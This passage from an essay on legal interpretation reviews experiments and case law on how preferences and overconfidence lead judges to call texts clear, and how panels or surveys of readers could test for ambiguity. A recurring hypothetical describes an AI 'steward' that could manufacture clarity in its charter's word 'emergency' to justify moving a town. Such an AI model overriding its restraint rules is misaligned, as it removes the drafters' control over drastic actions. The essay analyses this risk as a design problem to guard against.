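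A steward that honestly puts its reading at 0.65 could therefore move the town just by deciding that the rescue is worth 4 instead of 1, which is not outlandish when people may drown. Reading "emergency" as a sudden crisis would still be reasonable, yet the steward would have called the clause clear enough. This is manufactured clarity, but critics who checked the steward's account of the word "emergency" would find nothing wrong.

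A defender of Doerfler's view could reply that a restraint rule already contains a judgment about the stakes. When the drafters told the steward to prefer the less drastic reading, they decided which mistake was worse, and a steward that weighs the two again is overruling them. This reply justifies keeping L above B and the threshold above 0.5, but the steward still can't determine from the word "unclear" how much worse one mistake is than the other.

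The drafters could write a threshold of 0.9 into the charter. The steward would still estimate p, but it could no longer lower the threshold by assigning a higher value to the rescue. However, if the threshold for moving a town is 0.9, the threshold for closing a road for an afternoon should probably be lower. The drafters could instead list the kinds of action they worry about and set a threshold for each. This would take more work, but the steward still would not set L or B.

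## Whether preferences make readers see clarity

Kavanaugh and Doerfler disagree about clarity thresholds, but both accept that what judges want can affect whether they find a text clear. Researchers have tested this by giving people disputed texts and comparing their answers with their politics, policy preferences or sympathy for one side. Most of these experiments used law students or members of the public, and only a few measured how clear participants found the text.

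### Asking about yourself or about other readers

*Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, is the most direct test (excerpted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, 2010). It surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about statutory disputes, including the one in *Chapman* over LSD on blotter paper. The drug weighed 50 milligrams alone and five grams with the paper, and a five-year minimum sentence applied above one gram. Some versions of the survey asked whether the statute was ambiguous, and others asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about its meaning.

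Students with strong policy preferences were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous, as Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) recall in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*. This link largely disappeared when they were asked about ordinary readers instead. The researchers suggest that people judge whether a text is ambiguous by checking how sure they feel, and that wanting one side to win makes them feel surer. Asking about ordinary readers forces them to "look outside themselves".

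This is good evidence that a preference can make a text look clear, but weaker evidence that people call a text clear to get the result they want. According to *If the Text Is Clear* (Samaha 2018), the students apparently did not give final judgments, so nobody can say whether their findings of clarity would have changed who won.

Two critics whom Litigation and Trial quotes also had doubts about the survey. The law professor William Eskridge objected that it repeatedly asked which reading was "better", which a first-year student might take as a question about policy. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that the students saw only one clause. The judges in the LSD case knew that the statute set separate weights for pure and diluted PCP, another drug, but counted the whole mixture for everything else, which suggested that the paper counted too. Easterbrook was also surprised that so many students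 found the clause clear, since by his account every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice had thought it ambiguous. Inexperience may explain some of the students' confidence, because a beginner can easily miss a second reading, but it doesn't explain why students who cared more about the result missed it more often.

For their 2011 follow-up, Farnsworth and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. They asked the students who should win each case as a matter of policy, then told them to set that preference aside and choose a reading. Some students chose the reading that better fit the ordinary meaning of the text, some the one that better fit the drafters' intent, and some the one they thought ordinary readers would prefer.

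One case concerned a man who sold a pornographic video and said he did not know that a performer was under 18. The question was whether "knowingly" in the statute applied to the performer's age. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fit the ordinary meaning better, but only 37% thought ordinary readers would prefer it. Among students who strongly wanted the defendant to win, 11% thought the government's reading fit the ordinary meaning better, and 40% thought ordinary readers would prefer it.

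The students gave their preferences and their readings on four-point scales. Across four cases, each step towards the government in a student's policy preference went with a shift towards the government of about 0.53 points in the student's own view of the ordinary meaning, about 0.48 when the question was about the drafters' intent, and 0.21 when it was about ordinary readers. Asking about ordinary readers therefore reduced the effect by about three-fifths on average. The reduction was more than four-fifths in a case based on the gun trade in *Smith*, but only about half in a case about false statements to the government. Preferences and question wording together explained less than a fifth of the variation in the answers, so the students also disagreed for many other reasons.

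*Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013) draws the same conclusions as the follow-up and appears to be its published version rather than a new experiment. Cambridge University Press put it online in 2022.

The students in the follow-up only had to choose the better reading, and their preferences influenced that choice too. This weakens the case for Kavanaugh's proposal and supports Doerfler's view that dropping the clarity threshold would not remove the bias. However, the two surveys do not show whether judgments about clarity or about the better reading are more biased.

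The students also predicted how a court would rule in two of the cases, and their predictions again followed their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues treat this as a sign that people project their own wishes onto judges. But the shift was only 0.16 to 0.18 points for each step in preference, which is closer to the result for ordinary readers than to that for the students' own readings. Thinking about almost any other reader, except the drafters, may somewhat reduce the effect of preference.

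It is also hard to know whether the answers about ordinary readers were accurate. Asking ordinary readers would not settle this, because they have preferences too. Farnsworth and colleagues treat the ordinary reader as a thought experiment that helps people concentrate on what words conventionally mean. A lawmaker who wanted to use real readers' answers as a legal test would first need to solve the problem of those readers' preferences.

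### How appellate judges used a clarity test

Samaha asked 102 appellate judges, mostly state judges fairly new to their posts, how often they concluded that a statute's text was ambiguous or vague, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Most answered between 3 and 5. He also asked how often they found legislative history useful. Many courts consult legislative history only if the text is unclear, so a judge who disliked it could avoid it by rarely finding a text unclear. But the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. Many of these judges must therefore sometimes set aside legislative history they would have liked to use, or find a text unclear and have to consider legislative history they don't trust.

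Samaha then gave the judges two short cases. In the first, a company had used a name for a drug in safety tests but had not yet sold the drug, and the question was whether it had "used" the name "in commerce openly". In the second, an employer had not paid hourly workers for the time they took off to vote, and the workers argued that this was "penalizing" them "with a reduction in wages".

About half the judges also saw an extra source that favoured the plaintiffs: legislative committee reports in the drug case, and a government agency's interpretation in the voting case. Their instructions were to use it only if everything else left the statute "fairly or totally unclear". They rated the statute's clarity from 1 to 5 and had to ignore the extra source if their rating was 3 or more.

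| | Drug name, without the reports | Drug name, with the reports | Voting, without the agency's view | Voting, with the agency's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clarity rating | 3.14 | 3.35 | 2.94 | 3.50 |
| Judges who ruled for the defendant | 88% | 71% | 39% | 18% |
| Judges who ruled for the defendant, among those who rated clarity 3 or more | 92% | 86% | 35% | 15% |

In the drug case, the judges did roughly what the instructions required. The reports persuaded many of the judges who found the statute unclear, who were allowed to use them, and had no detectable effect on those who found it clear. In the voting case, judges who had seen the agency's view rated the statute as clearer, although they were supposed to ignore that view when rating it. Some probably also changed sides because of the agency's view while reporting that the text was clear enough without it, but that result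 was at the edge of statistical significance.

Samaha also looked for the behaviour that critics of clarity findings describe, in which a judge who dislikes the extra source raises the clarity rating to 3 or more to avoid it, or a judge who likes the source lowers the rating to use it. He could not confirm either pattern in either case.

The drug case was the better test of whether judges call a text clear to avoid an unwelcome source. Most judges favoured the defendant without the reports, so many of those who saw the reports had a reason to avoid them. In the voting case, most judges already favoured the workers, so few had a reason to avoid the agency's view. In the drug case, 71% of the judges who saw the reports found the statute clear enough to ignore them, compared with 72% of the judges who never saw any. This counts against the charge that judges routinely call unclear texts clear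 to avoid sources they dislike.

Some judges who saw an extra source do seem to have moved from a rating of 3 to a rating of 4, which did not change what the rules required of them. Samaha had not predicted this subtler effect and offers it only as a possibility. He calls it a "clarity cushion", meaning that the judge reports the case as easier than it is and avoids discussing an awkward source. An opinion written this way would misstate how hard the question was, even if the result was right.

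Each group had only about fifty judges, and some shifts could have cancelled each other out. Samaha did not ask about the judges' politics or their views of the parties. Few people have strong feelings about drug names, and neither case involved prison or a rule like lenity. The experiment therefore gives some reassurance about ordinary cases but little evidence about a judge who badly wants a result that a restraint rule would forbid.

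### Whether legal training protects judges

Farnsworth and colleagues doubted that judges are immune to the effect they found in students. In earlier surveys, students at the end of their first year of law school had shown as much bias as students at the start. The researchers also cite Supreme Court justices' votes since 1953 in divided criminal cases. Justices who voted for the government more often in constitutional cases also did so more often in cases about statutes and rules, with a correlation of 0.94. No method of reading a statute seems likely to produce that pattern. But the researchers grant that preferences are only part of the explanation, and the figures cover only disputes hard enough to split the Court.

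Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), tested this in an experiment with 253 state judges, 800 members of the public, more than 200 lawyers and a similar number of law students. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left water dispensers near the Mexican border had littered. Some participants read that these people were helping immigrants, and others that they were building a border fence. The researchers also measured each participant's cultural outlook, such as how much inequality and government interference they thought acceptable.

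The public's answers depended on whether the people in the story suited their outlook, and the students' answers depended on this only slightly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not depend on it, although the judges were as divided as the public over climate change and marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people which features of a case matter, and that this keeps their outlook from influencing how they reason about law but not how they think about other things.

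This is strong evidence against the crude view that judges simply decide cases by their politics. It tells us less about close cases, because the judges tended to agree that nobody had broken the littering law. If trained readers mostly saw one answer, the statute may have been unclear only to people without their training. The experiment also measured general outlook, and a judge who doesn't take sides on immigration might still feel sorry for a particular defendant.

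In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave a group of mostly federal trial judges up to fifty minutes with the papers of an international war crimes appeal, including briefs and an earlier decision. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the earlier decision weakly supported or weakly opposed him. Rates of upholding the conviction differed by up to 45% between the two defendants, but changing the precedent had no such effect, as Katz reports in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*. The judges gave only legal and policy reasons in writing and never mentioned the defendant's character.

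Those results are worrying, but each version of the case went to only six to eleven judges, as Samaha notes, and the law was unfamiliar to them. In a later experiment, Spamann and Daniel Klerman gave 61 federal judges a routine car accident case and found no effect of sympathy.

Preferences affected other judges in a dispute closer to those about lenity. Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked judges whether a man who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some judges read that he had come to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel, and others that he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. His reason for coming has no bearing on what forgery means, but according to Katz, the judges read the law more favourably for the father.

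Katz's experiments tested whether the method of interpretation changes how much sympathy matters. In one, 300 laypeople read four disputes, including one about a flight that left the gate 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off seven minutes after that. Under the law, passengers were owed $400 for a delay of eight hours in "commencement of flight". One version described a passenger who rarely complained and was seriously inconvenienced by the delay, and another described a habitual complainer who had hardly suffered. Katz told some participants to focus on the plain meaning of the text, some to focus on what the legislature would have intended, and some to take the most reasonable policy into account.

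Participants who considered policy supported the sympathetic person 26.4 percentage points more often than the unsympathetic one, and the gap was 21.7 points among those who considered intent. It disappeared among those who focused on plain meaning (−1.5 points). A second experiment with 339 legal practitioners found sympathy bias in only two of the four disputes, where focusing on the text again reduced it.

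The follow-up survey may have come out differently because it involved policy preferences. Students' views of the ordinary meaning followed those preferences at least as closely as their views of the drafters' intent did. A preference about what the law should cover is hard to separate from a judgment about what it does cover. A passenger's good manners are easier to ignore, and an instruction to look at the words may be enough to make readers set them aside.

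Katz also checked whether plain meaning helped by making the rules seem clearer or the answers more predictable, and found no sign of this. People can evidently read a text with less bias without finding it clearer. The results also suggest that a judge who considers policy before deciding whether a statute is clear may be swayed more by sympathy for one side. But Katz's participants had to guess at policy and intent without any documents, and a judge with a good legislative record would have less room to guess.

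### Overestimating agreement

A reader with no preference can still overestimate how clear a text is. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson 2008) tested laypeople and judges for what psychologists call "false consensus bias", the tendency to believe mistakenly that most others share one's view. The study used events that might or might not fit the words of an insurance policy, of a kind that courts had already disagreed about. Readers also disagreed, and tended to overestimate how many others shared their reading.

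Suppose 60 of 100 people think an insurance policy covers a snowmobile and 40 think it doesn't, but everyone believes 80 others would agree with them. Both groups will call the policy clear, even though nobody is lying or hoping for a particular result. A judge in either group would see no reason to apply *contra proferentem* against the insurer.

False consensus also limits how much it helps to ask how ordinary readers would read a text, because people may simply assume that others would read it as they do. The students in the follow-up cannot have relied entirely on this assumption, because their guesses about ordinary readers followed their preferences less closely than their own readings did. But a question that removes most of the influence of policy preferences can still leave people too confident that others agree with them.

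If judges overestimate agreement, their claims about plain meaning should often be wrong. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) checked such claims in 180 real disputes. In each, a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning by relying on one canon, or rule of thumb about language, over another. Critics have long called such canons window-dressing. In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that in almost any appeal a judge could find two canons that applied equally well and led to opposite results.

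Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they read the disputed words. In a typical case, about three-quarters of participants agreed on one reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in about four out of five cases. Lawyers whom Martínez rewarded for correctly predicting the majority's reading matched it about as often as the courts did. He concludes that judges who claim to follow the text mostly try to do so, though imperfectly.

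That is the best evidence against the view that talk of plain meaning plays no real part in how judges decide. If judges chose canons only to suit the result they wanted, they would not match the majority so often, unless the results they wanted happened to match it too. The lawyers had a reason to predict accurately and made about as many mistakes as the courts, which also suggests that many of the courts' mistakes were honest.

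But these results concern the best reading, and a restraint rule depends on whether there is another reasonable one. A court could choose the reading that three-quarters of readers share every time and still be wrong to call the text clear, because the other quarter read it differently. In about one case in five, most people chose a different reading from the one the court presented as plain.

### Lying, wanting and being too sure

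A judge may call a text clear while privately believing the other reading is reasonable. A second may believe the text is clear but would have seen the doubt if the other side had been more appealing. A third may have no preference and fail to notice how many careful readers disagree. All three judges could write identical opinions, and all three could be manufacturing clarity.

An experiment could distinguish judges who lie about what the law says from judges whose politics influence what they believe it says, because lying should become less common when people answer anonymously and earn money for accuracy. Furgeson, Babcock and Shane (2008) asked law students whether a hypothetical tax law was constitutional and gave them an incentive to choose the ruling that the legal evidence best supported. Liberal students were still more likely to strike down a law that cut taxes than one that raised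 them, and conservative students did the opposite. The students probably believed their answers, so their politics had influenced what they believed.

A researcher can detect the influence of a preference by changing the litigant or the policy at stake while keeping the legal question the same, as Furgeson, Kahan and Katz all did. If the answer changes, the preference had an effect. An overconfident reader would give the same answer each time, and a researcher would find the error only by comparing the agreement the reader expected with the actual agreement.

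None of these tests works on a single court opinion, because nobody can rerun *Pulsifer* with a more sympathetic defendant. A critic can often show that a court's reasons do not rule out the other reading, but can seldom show why the court thought they did. Accusing a court of bad faith therefore requires more evidence than accusing it of manufacturing clarity. The experiments give some reason to presume good faith, since students' preferences influenced their readings even when the researchers told them to set those preferences aside.

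Whether a judge is lying or sincere matters most for the choice of remedy. Punishing judges who misstate their views might deter lying, but it would not affect a judge who sincerely believes that the text is clear. The war crimes experiment suggests that requiring reasons might not help much either. However, Katz cites research in which bias fell when people wrote down a decision, took time to deliberate or signed a promise of impartiality.

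Asking how ordinary readers would understand the text helps a judge whose preferences have distorted his or her own reading. But a dishonest judge can lie about the answer, and an overconfident one will sincerely answer that everyone agrees. The overconfident judge needs to see how other people actually read the text. Even that evidence may not persuade a judge with a strong preference, who can dismiss those who disagree as careless or biased.

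Samaha suggests that courts could have staff withhold a source until the judges have decided whether the text is clear without it. This would work even on a judge who wanted to misuse the source, but he thinks it would be burdensome, because courts would have to reorganise briefs, hearings and discussions among judges. It would also not help with a judge who already cared about the result or was too sure of a first reading.

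The steward above the dam could have any of these faults. It might know that "emergency" is unclear and say otherwise, its wish to save lives might make the word seem clearer than it is, or it might wrongly assume that the town's residents read the word as it does. A charter that only required the steward to be honest would address only the first fault. None of these results came from testing an AI system for bias, so experiments on AI systems are needed to find out whether they have such biases.

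## Whether disagreement among reasonable readers can serve as the test

The people living below the dam can find out whether other competent readers agree with the steward that "emergency" covers a slow danger, but they cannot observe how sure the steward is. Under the competing-reasonable-reading test, a text is unclear whenever a second reasonable reading remains, however confident the interpreter is. In Gorsuch's version, the judge decides whether the other reading is reasonable. But other people's readings are also evidence of that, and anyone can collect them.

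Whether disagreement among reasonable readers shows that a text is ambiguous depends on what "ambiguous" means. Lawrence Solan distinguishes a narrow sense, in which the language has more than one meaning, from a broad one, in which people are unsure for any reason how the language applies. Two readers who argue about whether a nine-day reply is "prompt" may understand the word identically, so their disagreement shows ambiguity only in the broad sense. That is probably the right sense for a restraint rule, because either kind of uncertainty can deprive a person of fair warning. But a court that uses the narrow sense can admit that readers disagree and still call the text unambiguous.

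### Why courts refuse to count heads

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moskal v. United States* (1990) concerned a scheme to sell used cars with false mileage. Raymond Moskal's partners bought cars in Pennsylvania, rolled back the odometers and altered the titles to match. An accomplice submitted the altered titles in Virginia, where unsuspecting officials issued new ones showing the false mileage. A federal statute made it a crime to transport "falsely made" securities, including car titles, across state lines. Moskal argued that the Virginia titles were genuine documents that happened to contain a falsehood. He asked for lenity partly because the full Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already accepted that argument in another case.

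Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, refused to apply lenity merely because courts had divided over the statute. He reasoned that if such a division were enough, a single court that read a criminal statute too narrowly would bind every other court, including his own. He then found that the statute "unambiguously" covered Moskal. Justice Scalia replied for the three dissenters that "falsely made" describes how someone made a document. He compared it to "inexpensively made", since an inexpensively made painting can still sell for a high price. He listed federal courts and eight states that had read similar wording his way by 1939, when Congress adopted the phrase.

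Marshall's argument defeats a rule under which one contrary decision settles the matter. It is much weaker against a rule that requires several contrary decisions or treats them only as evidence. He also denied that Moskal was entitled to rely on the Tenth Circuit, citing an earlier case in which the Court had refused lenity because a defendant could foresee that it might review the issue and rule against him. That is a decent answer on fair warning, since people can tell from a split among courts that the law is unsettled, but it has no bearing on whether Congress authorised the punishment.

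Five years later, in *Reno v. Koray* (1995), the Court ruled against Koray, who had spent 150 days in a halfway house before starting his prison sentence. He could not leave without a federal agent, and he wanted the time deducted from his sentence as "official detention". The Court conceded that his reading was plausible "if the phrase is read in isolation". But federal bail law distinguishes defendants a judge detains from those a judge releases, and Koray had formally been released. Only Justice Stevens dissented, and he thought the confinement was "unquestionably" both official and detention.

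Koray had also pointed to a split among the appeals courts. The Court answered that a split doesn't make a statute ambiguous, and that lenity applies only when judges can make "no more than a guess" about what Congress intended. This threshold for clarity is so low that other judges' views hardly matter, because a court with any opinion of its own is doing more than guessing.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bell ExpressVu v. Rex* (2002) gives the fullest reasons for refusing to test for ambiguity by counting the readers on each side. A statute forbade decoding an encrypted subscription signal without authorisation from "the lawful distributor". Richard Rex and others helped Canadians subscribe to American satellite television, in part by supplying them with American mailing addresses. The American broadcasters were not lawful distributors in Canada, so nobody could authorise the decoding.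 The statute could be read either as making it illegal to decode their signals in every case or as not covering those signals at all. The Court listed six earlier cases that favoured the first reading and nine that favoured the second.

British Columbia's Court of Appeal noticed that judges on both sides had called the provision unambiguous. It concluded that legislation that can reasonably bear "two unambiguous but contradictory" interpretations must at least be ambiguous. It chose the narrower interpretation because offenders faced fines and prison.

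The Supreme Court of Canada reversed. Justice Iacobucci wrote that a court should not count decisions and adopt the reading that more of them support, and that it is equally wrong to assume from the outset that differing interpretations reveal an ambiguity. A court must first read the provision in its full context. He did so and found it unambiguous, partly because the ban on decoding "an" encrypted signal covers any such signal. The court below had drawn on a different word, the "the" before "lawful distributor".

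Iacobucci was right that judges should not begin by counting the readers on each side, because they may then never examine the argument that shows why one side was mistaken. But this is a reason to count them later, and he gave no good reason for ignoring the count once the judges have interpreted the text. He even borrowed the test of whether the words are ambiguous enough to make two people "spend good money" backing opposite views, which Canadians had by then been doing for most of a decade.

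### Where disagreement does count

Federal courts use reasonable disagreement as a test when a state prisoner asks them to overturn a conviction. In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), a man convicted of murder in California argued that his lawyer should have consulted experts on blood evidence. Applying the statute from *Alvarado*, which protects reasonable state rulings, the Supreme Court held that a state court's decision stands as long as "fairminded jurists could disagree" about whether it is correct. A federal judge who is sure the state court was wrong must therefore let the conviction stand if a fair-minded colleague could disagree.

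The fair-minded jurist standard is close to the competing-reasonable-reading test, because the deciding judge's own confidence isn't enough. The reviewing judge must decide whether a fair-minded jurist *could* disagree, and a count of how actual judges voted doesn't settle that. In *Williams v. Taylor* (2000), the Court criticised a lower court for treating a state ruling as reasonable because the lower court's own three judges had divided two to one. The reviewing judge therefore has to imagine a reader and decide whether that reader is fair-minded, but outsiders can't observe an imaginary reader any better than they can observe a judge's certainty.

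The Court thus lets possible disagreement protect a conviction in habeas cases, although in *Moskal* actual disagreement was not enough to prevent one. A reasonable explanation is that federal judges in habeas cases must respect a decision another court has already made, while lenity involves no such earlier decision. A defendant may still find the difference hard to accept.

Some insurance cases come closer to using disagreement among courts as the test. The California Court of Appeal's *ACL Technologies, Inc. v. Northbrook Property & Casualty Ins. Co.* (1993) quotes two of them, both about whether the word "sudden" in a policy was ambiguous. One held that substantial conflicting authority "merely serves to strengthen the conclusion" that a term has more than one meaning. The other accepted the argument only "to a certain extent". So even in these cases, a split supports a finding that judges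 reach on other grounds. The argument suits insurance because an insurer that keeps using a word after courts have divided over it could have chosen a better one, and the insurer loses money rather than liberty if a court is too generous to the policyholder.

In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner treats disagreement among courts as some sign that the wording left room for more than one credible meaning, as these insurance cases suggest. He describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court holds that a text unambiguously means one thing, an intermediate court reverses because it unambiguously means another, and the highest court says it unambiguously means a third. The highest court may well be right, but three serious courts have found "three incompatible certainties" in one sentence. Garner accepts that disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity, since judges make mistakes.

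### How much a split proves

A simple calculation illustrates Garner's position. Suppose each court has a 10% chance of missing the meaning of a clear statute, which has only one reasonable reading, and a 40% chance of choosing the less popular reading of an ambiguous statute, which has two. If seven courts rule independently, a four-to-three split like the one over Pulsifer's safety valve has a 2.3% chance of occurring if the statute is clear and a 29% chance if it is ambiguous. Because the split is nearly thirteen times as likely if the statute is ambiguous, it is strong evidence of ambiguity, though not proof.

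On these assumptions, a six-to-one split is evidence that the statute is clear. Exactly one of seven courts will favour the less popular reading 37% of the time if the statute is clear and 13% of the time if it isn't. Treating it that way deals with Marshall's worry about the single stray court without discarding the information in a nearly even split.

The calculation assumes that courts decide independently, but judges read one another's opinions. Four courts that follow the first to rule may add very little to it. Agreement can mislead for the same reason. *Let Sleeping Legal Dogs Lie* (Sparks, 2023) examines cases in which the Supreme Court reopened the meaning of a federal statute after the appeals courts had long agreed on it. A second reading can evidently go unnoticed, or unadopted, for decades.

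A judge's vote also may not reflect what the judge thinks the text means. Before the Supreme Court ruled in *King v. Burwell*, a dispute over health-insurance subsidies, six of the nine judges who had reached the merits sided with the government. Posner and Vermeule, in *The Votes of Other Judges, Part 1*, asked how anyone could then call the government's reading clearly unreasonable. But Posner, in *King v. Burwell and ideological voting*, pointed out that disagreement is evidence of ambiguity only if the judges acted in good faith. In the Canadian satellite case, Justice Huddart, who dissented in British Columbia, accused courts of something close to bad faith. She thought they had read the law narrowly to spare people penalties that Parliament clearly intended. If she was right, those decisions reflect the judges' dislike of the penalties and are very weak evidence of what the words mean.

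Sincere judges may also be answering different questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* suggests that another judge's vote is informative only if the two judges share the relevant parts of an interpretive method. A judge who cares only about the words would then ignore a colleague who relied on purpose. That seems too strict, because a judge might learn something about the words from someone with a different method, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trying to clarify the relevance of judicial disagreement* acknowledges in setting out the opposing view. For example, a colleague worried about a statute's purpose may have noticed an ordinary meaning that a stricter reader missed.

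It also matters why readers disagree. In *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, Choi distinguishes between readers lacking the information to choose between two interpretations and the text itself being indeterminate. Someone could test which is the case by letting the readers exchange arguments and then asking them again. If the dissenters in *Pulsifer* had changed their minds after studying the sentencing guidelines, the original split would have shown only that the guidelines are complicated. They had ample time to study them and still dissented. But people sometimes give in during discussion because they are outnumbered.

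### A panel, a survey or a score

Lawsuits produce readers haphazardly, and waiting for seven courts to rule would take too long, so a charter's drafters would have to arrange for readers in advance. The most obvious way is a fixed panel. Gersen and Vermeule (2007) proposed something similar for judges in *Chevron as a Voting Rule*. Each judge would vote for the better reading of a statute, without deciding whether the statute was clear or whether to defer to an agency, and a court could overturn the agency only by a supermajority. Deference would result from the voting rule, so it would not depend on judges obeying an instruction to defer. Similarly, a charter could let the steward move the town only if nine out of ten panel members thought the steward's reading was the better one.

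Voting avoids asking anyone how clear a text must be, but *The Costs of Voting Rule Chevron* (2007), a reply, was not persuaded that courts should replace that question with a vote. It also poses a particular problem for a restraint rule, because a vote measures disagreement and misses doubt that every reader shares. If all ten readers privately put the steward's reading at 60–40, all ten will vote for it, and a text that everyone finds doubtful will look clear. Asking each reader whether the *other* reading is reasonable would detect the doubt, but it would also bring back the word "reasonable," which judges have never managed to define.

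Drafters could instead survey ordinary readers. *Algorithmic Interpretation* (Tobia 2024) quotes a Supreme Court argument in which Chief Justice Roberts asked whether polling a hundred ordinary speakers of English would be the most useful way to settle a statute's ordinary meaning. In an earlier survey by Tobia, 97% of respondents said a truck was a vehicle and 45% said a canoe was. Those results would make it hard for a court to call "vehicle" clear as applied to canoes. Surveys suit everyday words much better than something like the safety valve, which readers can't interpret well without knowing how several provisions fit together. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, since Farnsworth and colleagues found that preferences affected answers less when they asked about ordinary readers.

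Choi proposes using a program instead of readers. The program analyses a large collection of texts and positions each word according to the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways end up close together. A score near 1 means that two words are very similar. "Vehicle" and "car" score 0.794, while "vehicle" and "crutches" score 0.095. The ranking of fourteen items by score closely matched the ranking in Tobia's survey, with a correlation of 0.857. Choi concludes that the text is often indeterminate in real cases, which is awkward for judges who rely on plain meaning.

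Tobia thinks the scores are useful for criticising judges' assumptions about language, but he thinks judges should not treat a score for two words as the answer to a legal question. Context can reverse the result. If someone says that a wheelchair is a useful vehicle for getting around a building when you have a broken leg, crutches seem to fit that sense of "vehicle" and a car does not. The scores can also fail to reveal disagreement. A canoe scores 0.199, much nearer to crutches than to a truck at 0.688, yet people were almost evenly divided about canoes. A score for "emergency" and "dam" would be even less help, because the argument is about a danger that may be ten years away.

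### How to rig ten readers

Suppose the charter appoints ten readers, and the town stays where it is if two or more of them reject the steward's reading. Eight accept it and two reject it, so the restraint rule applies. If somebody replaces the two dissenters with people who are certain to agree with the steward, the vote becomes ten to nothing and the town has to move. Similarly, adding two determined opponents to a unanimous panel will make any clause count as unclear. Neither change would have altered the result of a simple majority vote. The test is protective because it takes so few dissenters to apply the restraint rule, but this also lets a couple of appointments change the outcome.

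Removing dissenters is this easy only for someone who knows who they are. If the panel is appointed before anyone has read the clause, the likely number of dissenters depends on how common their view is among the candidates. The table shows the chance that at least two of the ten panelists will dissent.

| Share of possible readers who reject the steward's reading | Ten readers drawn at random | Two seats filled with certain supporters | Two seats filled with certain opponents |
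|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (as for a truck) | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| 25% | 76% | 63% | 100% |
| 55% (as for a canoe) | over 99% | 98% | 100% |

Manufacturing disagreement is much easier than suppressing it, as long as nobody knows in advance how the readers will vote. Two planted supporters of the steward reduce the chance of restraint only modestly, while two planted opponents guarantee restraint, even for a text as clear as "vehicle" applied to a truck. Drafters who fear an overreaching steward more than an obstructive opponent might accept that. They could also raise the threshold to three dissents. Two planted opponents would then block the steward only 22% of the time in the truck case, but an honest panel would also protect the town less often, 47% of the time instead of 76% when a quarter of readers disagree. A bigger panel would be a better solution, because with a hundred readers and a threshold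 of twenty dissents, two planted readers would make little difference in either direction.

Polling many readers doesn't prevent a loaded question from skewing the result. The steward could ask whether a danger that will probably drown thousands of people is an emergency, while a resident would prefer to ask whether officials may empty a town because of something that might happen nine years from now. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would probably produce different majorities from the same hundred readers. The choice of corpus can skew a computed score in a similar way. Choi found that scores vary substantially even between large, reputable corpora, so an interpreter that could try several and report only one would have a good chance of finding a score that supported its preferred reading.

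If disagreement outside the panel also counted, the parties could create it themselves. A company could pay for articles defending its reading of a contract, or keep suing until one court agreed with it. Parties can recruit commentators more easily than judges, which is a reason to give a split among courts more weight than a split among experts the parties have hired.

Most of these tricks have partial remedies. The charter could require that readers be drawn by lot from a list that existed before the dispute, forbid replacements once the dispute begins, and put each side's version of the question to half of the readers. It could also make dissenters say where their second meaning comes from. Garner's column supplies possible answers: a word with two meanings, a sentence with two structures, a description that fits two things, doubt about what legal act the words perform, or doubt about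 how a clause fits into the whole document. A reader planted to disagree would then have to give a specific reason that others could examine. But somebody would have to decide which reasons were good enough, and that person would be deciding whether the text is clear.

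## Whether someone other than the interpreter can decide what is clear

The European Union has spent more than forty years trying to control how national courts decide that a text is clear. Judges in each member state apply EU law, but the Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what it means. If a Swedish case depends on a doubtful point of EU law, the Swedish judges can pause the case, refer the question to the Court of Justice, and then apply its answer. Lower courts can usually choose whether to refer. A court of last instance, whose rulings nobody can appeal, must refer, because its mistakes would otherwise become settled law in that country.

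A supreme court must refer unclear questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, but it can decide a question itself if the answer is obvious. Lawyers call this exception *acte clair* (French for "clear act"). The duty to refer isn't quite a restraint rule, since it sends the decision to another court instead of favouring the less drastic reading. But like a restraint rule, it applies only when the law is unclear, so a court can avoid it by declaring the law clear.

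### Obvious to every other court

The exception comes from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982). Italian textile firms objected to a health inspection levy on imported wool and argued, among other things, that an EU regulation overrode it. The Ministry of Health replied that the regulation did not cover wool, and that this was too obvious to need a reference. Italy's Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether a court of last instance could decide for itself that a point was too obvious to refer.

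The firms thought it risky to let supreme courts judge which questions were reasonable, while the Italian government thought it absurd to forbid judges to interpret a provision they had to apply. The Court of Justice took a middle course, holding that a court of last instance need not refer a question if EU law is irrelevant to the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already answered it, or if the answer is so obvious that it leaves "no scope for any reasonable doubt". But before judges rely on obviousness, they must be satisfied that courts elsewhere in the EU and the Court of Justice would find the answer "equally obvious". They must also compare the different language versions, allow for the special vocabulary of EU law, and read the provision in light of EU law as a whole.

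Like the question that reduced bias among Farnsworth's law students, the requirement about other courts makes judges ask how other readers would see the text. It is also very demanding. Nils Wahl, an advocate general who advised the Court of Justice, wrote in 2015 that on a rigid reading, finding a true *acte clair* was about as likely as meeting a unicorn (Nilsson 2026, *How Swedish Courts Give Reasons when Deciding not to Refer*).

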